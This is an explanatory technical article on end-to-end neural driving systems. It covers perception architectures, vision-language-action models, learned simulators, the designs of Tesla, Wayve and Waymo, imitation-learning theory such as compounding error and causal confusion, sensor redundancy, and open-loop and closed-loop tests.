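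A network that learns to steer from camera images needs examples of recovering from errors. Without them, a small error leads to an unfamiliar view, which leads to a larger error, and the car slowly drifts off the road. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, created such examples by mounting three cameras behind the windscreen. The left camera recorded roughly what the central one would have recorded if the car had drifted left, and they paired that image with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. They created further shifts and rotations by warping the images, assuming that everything below the horizon was flat ground.

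The training data came from about 72 hours of driving, mostly in New Jersey, in all sorts of weather. The team kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included a higher share of frames from curves so the network would not just learn to go straight. The network had nine layers and 250,000 parameters. It took in the image from the central camera and produced one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The team used 1/r because r is infinite on a straight road, while 1/r is zero.

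On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. In simulation, Bojarski and colleagues counted each human intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy, so 98% would mean one intervention every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of a motorway without an intervention. This was a big improvement on the network's predecessor, which drove a radio-controlled car and crashed about every 20 metres in complex surroundings.

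The network's early layers responded to the edges of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled road edges for it. When the input was a picture of a forest with no road, those layers produced mostly noise. But the network's only output was a steering command, so it could not indicate that there was no road.

One question behind NVIDIA's PilotNet project was whether video paired with steering commands contains enough information to learn to steer (*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, 2020). It contains enough to learn to keep to a lane, but not which way to turn at a junction, where the same image can come before a left or right turn depending on the driver's destination. Modern networks therefore also receive a route.

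### From several cameras to one scene

A car on a city street needs views to the side and rear, and current systems commonly use six to eight cameras. Many of these systems process the images in four steps.

An image encoder first turns each region of each picture into a feature, a list of numbers that captures the region's appearance and context. The encoder learns which numbers to produce by being trained to reduce the loss, so engineers don't define what the numbers mean.

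As in live map construction, the network then places the features in a shared space, because the front camera may show the van's rear doors while a side camera shows its cab. In 2020 Jonah Philion and Sanja Fidler of NVIDIA published an influential way to do this, known as Lift, Splat, Shoot. For each image region the network produces a feature c and a set of probabilities α for different distances d. It places a weighted copy of the feature at every distance along the line of sight:

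c_d = α_d · c

If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to 20 m and 0.3 to 30 m, the method places 70% of the feature's strength at the first location and 30% at the second. It then adds up the features from all the cameras in each cell of a top-down grid. BEVFormer, published in 2022, instead starts from a grid cell, calculates where that cell would appear in each image, and gathers the features there. Cells in front of the van, at the van and behind it may all draw on the same pixels, so the network has to learn which cell contains the van.

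The network then shifts its features from past frames to allow for the car's own movement and combines them with the current ones. This supplies speeds, which a single image lacks, and can keep some information about a cyclist who has just passed behind a van. How long that information lasts depends on the design. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, *Alpamayo-R1*, an NVIDIA model from late 2025, takes in two seconds of video from each of four cameras, so its input doesn't include a cyclist who has been out of view for longer than that.

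Finally, a decoder turns the combined features, the route and the car's current speed into a path. It usually uses attention, which weights each feature by its relevance to the output. Some designs leave out the top-down grid and pass image features straight to a large network, which then has to learn the geometry during training.

### How cameras give distance

A camera records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled, so a small van nearby and a large lorry further away can fill the same pixels. Software must infer the distance from clues such as the usual size of vans or where the wheels meet the road.

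The second clue shows how sensitive the estimate can be. On a flat road,

Z = f · h / y

where Z is the distance, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, h is its height above the road and y is how many pixels below the horizon the wheels appear. The table assumes a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and errors that place the wheels too close to the horizon.

| True distance | Pixels below horizon | Estimate with a one-pixel error | Estimate with a half-degree pitch error |
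|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 150 | 20.1 m | 22.6 m |
| 50 m | 60 | 50.8 m | 70.5 m |
| 100 m | 30 | 103.4 m | 239 m |

A trained network combines many clues and can correct for pitch by finding the horizon, so its errors should be much smaller than those in the last column. But the same geometry applies to any software, and distant objects cover few pixels. Movement helps the network judge distance, because nearby objects shift more between frames than distant ones. It helps least with a vehicle directly ahead travelling at the same speed, because that vehicle stays the same size and in the same place in the image.

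The cameras cannot see the space behind the van. Moravec and Elfes's grid marked a cell as unknown if the sonar had gathered no evidence about it. A neural network computes a value for every cell, and if it has no category for "unknown", that value reflects what usually occupied such places in training. This often helps, because a kerb that disappears behind a van nearly always continues on the other side. But the network will also tend to predict empty road in the hidden stretch, since most hidden stretches in the recordings were empty. If the developers left hidden cells out of the loss, training did not directly control the output there.

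Tesla's latest software, FSD version 15, shows the driver a video of the street from a virtual camera above the car. Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk erklärt, wie Teslas Reality View entsteht*, reports that a model with one billion parameters generates the video. There is no real camera above the car, so the model has to fill in any surface that the car's cameras cannot capture. A detailed picture is therefore poor evidence that the car detected everything in it.

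### Occupancy networks

Early camera systems mostly produced lists of labelled objects and had trouble with objects that fit no label. In 2022, Tesla presented an alternative called an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates from the camera images whether something fills each one. It may also estimate how the contents are moving. Because the cubes cover three dimensions, they can represent a ladder that sticks out above the road from the back of a van.

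The usual loss for one cube is

−[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

where p is the network's probability that the cube is occupied and y is 1 if it really was and 0 if not. For an occupied cube, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. The true values can come from test cars with lidar. Developers can also reconstruct them from a whole recording, including later frames in which the car has driven past the van and its cameras have captured the far side.

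Like Moravec's grid, an occupancy network's output needs no object categories. But a probability of 0.93 from the network means that similar images usually went with an occupied cube in training, whereas in Moravec's grid it meant that several range readings had pointed to the same cell. More frames don't necessarily correct a mistake. If the side of a pale trailer looks like bright sky, the network may give it a low probability in every frame, and those frames are no more independent than three echoes of the same misleading reflection.

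### Networks built around the plan

Engineers can train such a network on occupancy alone and leave the driving to a planner. But a perception loss penalizes mistakes of the same size equally, so missing a car parked far off to one side adds as much to the loss as missing a car in the lane ahead, though only the second mistake affects the drive.

UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues described in 2023 in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, links perception to the plan. It has separate parts for tracking road users, mapping lanes, forecasting movement, predicting occupancy and planning. They pass learned features to one another instead of boxes and labels. All the parts share one loss:

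L = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan

The last term measures the error in the planned path, and backpropagation uses that error to adjust tracking and mapping as well. The other terms keep the intermediate outputs readable. Training everything from scratch at once was unstable, so the team trained tracking and mapping first and then the whole system. While driving, UniAD also uses a classical planning step that moves its planned path away from cells it predicts will be occupied.

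UniAD's parts mostly run one after another. NVIDIA's PARA-Drive, from 2024, runs them in parallel on shared features, which is faster. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) describes a similar design for Tesla's network, which can also output vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries for engineers to inspect. When a network produces these outputs in parallel with the planned path, the path does not have to depend on them, so the network may detect a cyclist and still plan a path that doesn't account for her.

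### Models that produce an explanation and a path

Handling some scenes takes general knowledge that driving recordings rarely contain. If a police officer is waving traffic around a crash, the car has to interpret the gestures and predict what everyone else is about to do. Vision-language models learn much of this knowledge from huge collections of text and images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model that also outputs a driving path.

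Waymo tried a similar approach in 2024 with EMMA, a research model based on Google's Gemini. Vanhoucke's *Foundation models For autonomous driving* shows that EMMA's inputs were camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent movements written out as text. Its output was a series of future positions for the car. Understanding AI reports that EMMA handled complicated scenes better than a traditional modular system but had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Models that write one token (a word or part of one) at a time can also have long and unpredictable response times.

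NVIDIA's Alpamayo models divide the work between two networks. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that a vision-language model first writes a "Chain-of-Causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. For example, the text might say that the car should slow because a parked van blocks the lane. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates the path using the internal features that the first model computed while reading the images and writing the text.

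The two networks have different losses. For the text, training raises the probability of each word in a reference explanation, given the images and the words before it. For the path, it uses a method called flow matching. Let a be the recorded human action and ε some random noise. Training mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

z_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · a

The action expert has to predict the velocity a − ε, which leads from the noise to the action. In one dimension, if the noise is 1, the human action is 5 and t is 0.25, the mixture is 2 and the correct velocity is 5 − 1 = 4. To drive, the system starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities in a few steps, ten in NVIDIA's sample code. Different starting noise can lead to different paths, such as waiting behind the van or passing it, so the method doesn't have to average the two.

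Neither loss measures whether the path follows from the explanation, and NVIDIA added reinforcement learning to its first Alpamayo model partly to reward agreement between the two. NVIDIA also offers its newest model as an automatic labeller that writes explanations for driving clips. By default, the labeller has access to the path the car went on to take, so it writes a likely reason for a decision already made. That explanation can be useful for training even if it isn't the reason the human driver had.

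That model, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026). It has 34 billion parameters, including two billion in the action expert, and accepts up to seven cameras. In a test on 1,434 difficult recorded scenes, it proposed six paths for each. The closest of the six was on average 0.911 m from the human path over 6.4 seconds, almost the same as the 0.916 m for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. This measure is lenient, because a car has to choose one path without knowing which is closest. On NVIDIA's own test of driving reasoning, the new model scored 0.433, behind OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 at 0.502.

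Writing an explanation also takes time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) finds that reasoning is the main source of delay in an earlier model in the family, followed by generating the path. NVIDIA presents Alpamayo 2 Super mainly as a teacher model. Developers can use its outputs to train a compact model that runs on the car's computer, a process called distillation.

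### Reinforcement learning and learned simulators

An imitation loss rewards a model for behaving like people, including their bad habits, and the model learns little about situations that are rare in the recorded data. Vanhoucke warns that copying an expert is an incomplete objective that can produce dangerous behaviour. His example is a Waymo model that simulates traffic by predicting movements much as a language model predicts words. After imitation alone, it put vehicles too close to a pedestrian and to the vehicle in front. Waymo then trained it to prefer the better-ranked of its own outputs, after which it yielded to the pedestrian and stopped as a human driver would.

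Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a two-stage recipe in which imitation produces a competent driver and reinforcement learning then improves it on rare and dangerous cases. In the second stage the system tries things out and receives a reward for the results. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected total

J(θ) = E[Σ γ^t · r_t]

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward can include a safe distance from others, a smooth ride and few human interventions, none of which the imitation loss contains.

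Choosing the reward is difficult. Suppose engineers give 1 point for each metre of progress and subtract 1,000 for a collision. A manoeuvre that gains 3 m with a 1 in 500 risk of collision is then worth 3 − 2 = +1 point on average. The system will learn to do it, although no sensible driver would take that risk to gain 3 m.

Learning to drive by trial and error on real streets is slow and dangerous, though Wayve began that way on a small scale. Its first demonstration system learned to drive in a day from camera footage and a safety driver's occasional corrections, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Developers now do most trial-and-error training in simulation, and the simulator is increasingly a neural network too.

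Elluswamy describes Tesla's simulator as the driving network with inputs and outputs swapped. The driving network takes in the situation and produces an action, while the simulator takes in the previous situation and an action and produces the next situation as video for eight cameras. The two run in a loop, each supplying the other's input. In one example, Tesla's earlier software passed close to someone walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. Tesla replayed the scene in the simulator with newer software, which gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also take an ordinary motorway recording and make another car cut in.

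Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo's simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds. The simulator generates lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo (2026) says engineers can control the simulation through the car's actions, the layout of the scene or a written description, and gives a simulated encounter with an elephant as an example. It says they can also replay a real drive in which the car yielded, to find out whether it could have gone ahead safely. Wayve has its own model, GAIA-3, for generating test scenes.

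These simulators let the car practise events that would be too dangerous to stage. Their weakness is that they also learn from recordings. Elluswamy counts it as an advantage that the same data can train both Tesla's driving network and its simulator, but anything missing from the data may then affect both. For instance, if the simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, the car can learn to push into gaps in traffic, and its results in the simulator will look excellent.

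### The designs of Tesla, Wayve and Waymo

Tesla's network takes in camera video, audio, the car's own motion, and maps and navigation data, but not an HD map. In Elluswamy's illustration, seven cameras and 30 seconds of history produce roughly two billion tokens of input. The output is two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands. With so much input, the network can easily learn a false connection, and he gives the example of braking because tree branches are moving. Tesla's main remedy is to collect examples of unusual events from its customers' cars and train on them.

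Version 15 of FSD enlarged the network from about one billion to about ten billion parameters, according to 凤凰网. Nedelea adds that Tesla trained its new image-interpreting software on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its humanoid robots. These videos don't include steering commands, so they presumably teach the network more about how scenes look and move than about how to drive. Each car has two computers that run copies of the same networks and check each other. This protects against a hardware failure, but identical networks are likely to make the same mistake about the same image.

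Wayve has to fit one system to many manufacturers' cars. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that building a separate network for each application would overload the company, so it needs one large model that adapts quickly. Counterpoint Research's *British Wayve of Robotaxis* describes a single end-to-end system that learns directly from raw sensor data. The design may be less uniform than that, because Understanding AI found a 2024 Wayve post about an "Emergency Reflex subsystem", which the company trains with simulation and can supply with data from additional sensors.

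Waymo trains three large parts together. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs both objects and learned features. A driving vision-language model, trained using Gemini, interprets the camera images more slowly. Both feed a world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, draws a detailed map and generates the car's path. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same three parts still in place this year, with text prompts and the vehicle's history among the inputs.

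Waymo uses the example of a burning vehicle to show how the encoder and the vision-language model divide the work. The encoder may correctly find that the lane beside the vehicle is clear, while the vision-language model signals that the car should turn around or take another route. The encoder matters more when something appears from behind a parked car and there is no time for the vision-language model to generate an explanation. The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones with the same structure.

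Waymo's system is end-to-end in the same sense as Tesla's because, as Anguelov points out, the term refers to how a system is trained and doesn't specify its architecture. Anguelov favours "a few large components" because they simplify development, but told an interviewer that "there is no consensus yet if it should be one component".

Tesla and Wayve think a single learned network should do the whole job of driving, from camera images to controls. They argue partly from the Bitter Lesson, AI researchers' name for the observation that simple designs with more data and computing power have tended to overtake designs with more human engineering. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy adds that every interface between modules loses information and that the parts of driving are too closely connected to separate. He shows a Tesla crossing into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A rule against entering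 the oncoming lane would have sent the car through the water, and he considers it hopeless to write down how much water justifies breaking the rule. He also says a single network has a predictable response time, though it would lose some of that predictability if it wrote out its reasoning before each action.

The puddle is a better argument against handwritten rules than against components such as Waymo's, which exchange learned features. The companies' evidence on adapting to new places also doesn't show whether a single network is better than a divided one. Elluswamy says Tesla's software drove in China before the company had trained it on any Chinese data, and Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, says Wayve has driven in more than 500 cities without tuning the system for each. Both claims suggest that the networks learned something general about driving, but neither includes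 a rate of interventions or a comparison of the two designs on the same sensors and data.

According to Understanding AI, both sides probably exaggerate the difference. Without its sensor-fusion encoder, Waymo's system would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's, and Waymo could remove the encoder if it stopped being useful. For now, Waymo keeps it mainly for speed and accurate positions.

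## What theory predicts about how each approach fails

Tesla, Wayve and Waymo argue for their designs mostly from experience with their own cars. Researchers have tried to work out mathematically how a learned driver or a modular one should fail, but their proofs depend on assumptions that only partly hold for real cars.

### Compounding error

A driver who stays in the lane never shows a network how to get back to it, as Pomerleau realised in 1989. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a network picks the wrong action with probability ε per step in the situations that the human expert encountered. When the network itself drives for T steps, the expected number of wrong steps can grow in proportion to

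T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If a mistake had no effect on what came next, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε, or 0.1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the network never recovers, it gets that step and all later ones wrong, a total of T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and adding up over all t gives about 4.9 wrong steps in the example, which is half the bound but still nearly 50 times 0.1.

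The T²ε bound assumes that the network never recovers from a mistake. That is too pessimistic for a car that drifts two centimetres, since the view from its cameras hardly changes. The bound is also uninformative for longer drives. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps, but with ε = 0.001 the bound allows 36,000 wrong ones. It shows how errors can grow, but it can't predict how often a car will crash.

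Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), trains the network on situations that its own driving leads to. The network drives, an expert labels each situation with the correct action, and the new examples join the training data for the next version. The bound then becomes uTε, where ε is the error rate in those situations and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is about 1 and the bound in the example is 0.1. But u can be as large as T for mistakes that can't be undone, such as pulling out in front of a lorry, and the advantage over plain copying then disappears.

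DAgger also needs an expert who can label any situation, including dangerous ones. Developers therefore look for substitutes, such as the shifted views from NVIDIA's side cameras. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes adding noise to the expert's driving so that the recordings include recoveries. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses an expert in a simulator, but assumes that other road users won't react for a short time. Training on unusual situations can also make a network slightly worse at easier ones. In *DriveZero* (2026), training on simulated unusual scenes raised the score on the harder stage of a test by 8.3 points and lowered it on the other stage by 1.8.

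There is good evidence that a network drives better when it is trained on situations its own driving leads to. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-based model called LTFv6 in a simulator reconstructed from real drives. More training on human paths cut the average gap between the model's planned path and the human one from 4.34 m to 0.60 m. But its driving score, which rewards progress and gives zero for a scene with an at-fault crash or a departure from the road, fell from 26.5% to 12.8%. When the model instead drove and a "teacher" program labeled the situations it reached, the score rose to 41.8%. Copying human paths did help a second model, raising its score from 3.9% to 25.2%, but the teacher raised it to 37.1%.

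The teacher had learned by trial and error in a simulator that contained only map lines and boxes around road users. Practice there takes little computation because the computer doesn't have to draw images. In this case, an explicit world model helped train networks that drive from cameras.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) also found a limit to plain copying. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, they trained networks on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Errors on recorded drives kept falling as the data grew, but in simulated motorway driving, the distance between departures from the road stopped improving at around 1 km, after 256 hours of training data. They attribute this partly to differences between the situations the expert encountered and those the network encountered. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that before any closed-loop training, openpilot, an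 open-source driver-assistance model, failed sideways 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as it hit something in front. Compounding steering errors would produce that pattern, but openpilot also cannot turn at junctions, which probably explains some of it.

Whether copying must suffer from the squared term depends on what one assumes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions no method can avoid it, even one that can ask the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that plain copying can achieve linear growth if the same network makes every decision, the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and some setting of the weights reproduces the expert exactly. The training must also use a logarithmic loss, which penalises the network for giving the expert's action a low probability. A driving network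 meets the first condition, but people vary in how they drive, and they react to things that the car's cameras don't record, so an exact match is unlikely.

Steering is also continuous, so a network never matches an expert's steering angle exactly, as it could match a chess move. This can make the problem much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct control problems in which the errors of a smooth, deterministic network grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances in those systems die away by themselves. The growth stays limited if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. In simulations of such a problem, sampling actions from a diffusion model and committing to several actions at a time also helped.

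Some driving networks have similar features. Alpamayo samples its paths, and most current networks plan several seconds ahead, although a car that replans ten times a second carries out only the start of each plan. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, suspect that Waymo's practice of choosing each movement from a fixed list also limits how much errors compound. Simchowitz and colleagues' result concerns a worst case, and they don't show that ordinary driving is one.

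Compounding error comes from imitation, not from using cameras or lacking a map. Stanley's steering rule calculated a correction for any distance from the path, whether or not a person had ever driven there. A planner that learned by imitation is not guaranteed to produce such a correction, even in a car with a map.

### Causal confusion

A network can also learn to predict the driver's actions from the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn from the same drives, except that one also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. When it drives, however, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never brakes. The other network can't see the light,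 so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians ahead, and it drives well.

In causal inference terms, imitation learns P(a | x), the probability of an action a given the input x, but safe driving requires P(a | do(x)), the probability that the expert would take action a if someone set x from outside. For example, if a mechanic switched the brake light on by hand, a human driver would not brake.

The car's own speed and recent movements can have the same effect as a visible brake light, which few developers would leave in view. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at ten frames a second. The rule "do what you did in the previous frame" is then correct in 299 of 300 frames, but a car that follows it will never start moving. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists this "inertia problem" among several forms of causal confusion and calls the whole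 family a standing hazard, since nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. It also cites researchers who consider the trouble ordinary compounding error under another name.

De Haan and colleagues support their account with an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one that didn't. But when the networks drove, the one with the history covered about half the distance and needed 2.94 interventions on average, compared with 1.30 for the other. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

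Newer designs have the problem too. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a six-camera system that passed a top-down grid of 100 by 100 cells to its planner. The planner gave weight to distant and irrelevant cells, which suggested that it had memorised landmarks. Hiding the far left and right of the grid, without retraining, raised the system's success rate on simulated routes from 36% to 41%. Training with the grid compressed to 25 by 15 raised it to 57%, although the error on recorded paths barely changed. At 20 by 12 the success rate fell back to 41%, presumably because the planner had lost information it needed. On recorded real drives, compression made a difference of only about one point in 87.

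Most remedies withhold, at least some of the time, the input that a planner could use as a shortcut. Naumann and colleagues left out the car's history entirely. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes a Waymo system that randomly dropped past motion during training, and *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) mentions planners that mask the car's own state or remove the vehicle in front. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) separates the scene and the car's motion into two branches, because planners use motion as a shortcut on benchmarks when they can.

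But hiding an input can cause new errors. VaVAM, the second model in Da Col and colleagues' tests, doesn't receive the car's speed. On fast roads it planned paths that were much too slow, and the controller turned the sudden braking into swerves. Limiting combined braking and cornering raised its score from 37.1% to 50.6%.

Hand-written rules largely avoid causal confusion, because engineers choose what each decision depends on. A network that receives an HD map is still prone to it. If the map matched the road on nearly every training drive, the network could learn to follow the map and give little weight to new lane markings.

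### How much data each approach needs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that end-to-end learning needs far too much data. Both worked at Mobileye, whose own systems are modular. They first consider how much data it takes to check a finished system. If it fails in two of every million situations, engineers must test about 500,000 situations to expect a single failure, and they need at least that many to distinguish this rate from one in a million. The number grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, so checking for serious crashes requires an enormous driving distance. They expect training to take several orders of magnitude more data than checking.

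Meaningful intermediate steps offer a way round this. To hit another vehicle because of a detection failure, the car must meet a vehicle in a dangerous position and also miss it:

P(failure) = P(danger) · P(miss | danger)

If dangerous vehicles are no harder to detect than others, then P(failure) ≤ P(danger) · P(miss). When P(danger) and P(miss) are each one in 1,000, the failure rate is at most one in a million, yet engineers can estimate both from tens of thousands of examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua multiply the probabilities of three events, each one in a million. They allow for slight dependence with a factor of 1.1 per event and get about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

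The argument for the assumption about dangerous vehicles is that they are close to the car, and that rare types of vehicle are more likely to be at the roadside than straight ahead. This is reasonable for ordinary traffic. But an overturned lorry lies across the road, which makes it dangerous and also makes it look unlike the lorries in the training data.

They also assume that the car almost never fails when all its modules work, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. This leaves out mistakes in how engineers divided up the task. The perception module may correctly detect a van, the prediction module may correctly predict that it will stay put, and the planner may pass it at the specified distance just as the van's driver opens the door. More data on each module would not reveal that the specification was wrong.

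The argument is about whether engineers can check intermediate steps, and they can also do this in end-to-end systems with readable intermediate outputs, such as Waymo's and UniAD. But a count of missed vehicles is a weaker indicator of crash risk if the planned path doesn't depend on those outputs.

Recent theory on language models supports a weaker version of the claim. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares models that learn from every step of a calculation with models that learn only from the final answer. The amount of data needed does not grow with the number of steps when the model sees every step, but it can grow in proportion to that number, though not exponentially, when the model sees only the answer. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the steps are hard to learn but the final answer is the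 same whatever the steps are. Driving has milder cases, since a car can stop for an obstacle without knowing what it is. These proofs concern models that apply one rule repeatedly to a string of symbols, so they carry over to driving only by analogy.

The practical reply to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua is that learned systems keep improving with scale. Baniodeh and colleagues trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving and found that failures in closed-loop simulation fell as a power law in computing power. But the models' inputs were road lines, traffic-light states and boxes around road users, so the result shows that learned planning benefits from scale when perception has already supplied an explicit world model.

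The evidence for learning directly from cameras is more mixed. Naumann and colleagues estimate that after training on 8,192 hours of driving, their smaller network would need about 4,000 more hours to reduce its error on recorded drives by 1%, and 273,000 more to reduce it by 5%. A larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours, so the smaller network was part of the limit. Holtz and colleagues found that a planner that outputs a single fixed answer improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while a diffusion planner improved at a steady rate up to their largest dataset. The choice of data also matters, since in a study cited in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

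These results weaken the claim that end-to-end learning needs an impractical amount of data to drive competently. They don't show whether it can reach failure rates of one in a million or lower, because the models tested failed far more often than that.

### Errors and lost information in a modular pipeline

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that in modular designs, errors can build up from one module to the next and information gets lost between them. If perception, prediction, planning and control are each independently right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the result, the whole chain is right 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the time.

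This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that later modules never correct earlier ones. In practice, tracking software can fill in a vehicle that the detector missed for one frame. End-to-end training can compensate for more errors, because the later parts learn from the earlier parts' imperfect outputs and can adapt to their usual mistakes.

No later module can recover information that an interface has dropped. Suppose half the stopped vans with a given description are parked and the rest are waiting in traffic. A planner that has only the description will be wrong half the time. Knowing whether the rear door is open might settle nine cases in ten, but the planner can't use that information if the interface has no field for it. Better planning software won't help, although engineers can add the field once they know that doors matter.

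In principle, extra information can never make a planner worse, because the planner could ignore it. Holtz and colleagues' planner did worse with more information because it had to learn from limited data what to ignore. A narrow interface can therefore protect a learned planner from false cues, if it keeps the information the planner needs. Engineers who design an interface by hand have to guess which information that is. Training can produce a compressed interface automatically, but people may not be able to read it.

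### Redundancy and disagreement between sensors

A car can also guard against errors by detecting the same object in two ways. If a camera and a lidar each miss one object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. But some causes affect both. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, the probability of a double miss is

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

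or about one in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the shared causes, so making the sensors individually better at everything else would hardly help.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua apply the same multiplication to a camera and a radar. Their dependence factor of 1.1 means that a miss by one sensor makes a miss by the other only 10% more likely. If the two sensors shared a tenth of their misses, the factor would be about 100.

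Cameras and lidar fail independently in some conditions. Darkness affects a camera much more than a lidar, which supplies its own light. Thick fog, spray and dirt can affect both. Neither can see a child behind a parked van, so the two sensors share nearly all failures to detect hidden road users, and adding a second sensor at the same viewpoint helps almost not at all. Software can also cause a shared failure, for example if one network combines data from both sensors and has never learned to recognise a fallen ladder.

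A prior map provides a second source of information only about things that stay put, such as a stop sign hidden by a branch. Its errors have little to do with glare or darkness, but some conditions can cause both the map and the sensors to fail. Snow that hides the lane markings may also disrupt localization, and roadworks make the map wrong and leave markings that confuse the cameras.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that additional sensors can make a car less safe, because they may disagree with the cameras and the software must then choose between them. This is a real difficulty. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will miss very little, but it will also brake for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it will fail to brake for any obstacle that one of them misses.

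Software can do better by weighing the reports, much as Moravec's grid combined sonar readings. Suppose the chance of an obstacle ahead is 1 in 1,000, and the radar detects 99% of obstacles and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. The radar reports an obstacle, but the camera software reports a clear road. If the camera misses only one obstacle in 1,000, the combined probability of an obstacle is about 1 in 10,000, and the car should probably carry on. If low sun makes the camera miss half of all obstacles, the probability rises to about 1 in 20, and the car should slow down.

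Musk's objection is therefore strongest when the software doesn't detect that the camera has a poor view. It would then use the 1 in 10,000 figure and dismiss a correct radar warning. A camera-only car never has to resolve such a disagreement, but it also has no radar report to raise its estimate. In the same low sun, its software would put the chance of an obstacle at only about 1 in 2,000, even if it allowed for the glare.

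## Tests on recorded drives and in simulation

Theory predicts which errors to look for but not how often a particular system makes them, so researchers measure that mostly with recorded drives and simulators. In an open-loop test, a network plans a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and evaluators compare its plan with the human driver's path. The plan doesn't affect the recording, so if the network plans to drive into the back of a delivery van, the next frame still comes from the human's car, which is already steering around the van. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine what happens next, so if the car drifts towards the van, the system has to correct the drift itself.

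Open-loop tests need few resources and use real images. Closed-loop tests of unproven software need a simulator, because a failure on a real street could kill someone. NAVSIM, one of the tests in the table, falls between the two.

| Test | Type | What the system faces | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Open-loop | Recorded city drives | Distance from the human path, collisions along the planned path |
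| WOD-E2E (Waymo) | Open-loop | 4,021 recordings of rare situations | Closeness to paths that human raters liked |
| NAVSIM | In between | One four-second plan per recorded scene | Collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort |
| nuPlan | Closed-loop | Recorded traffic as boxes and mapped lanes, without images | Much the same as NAVSIM |
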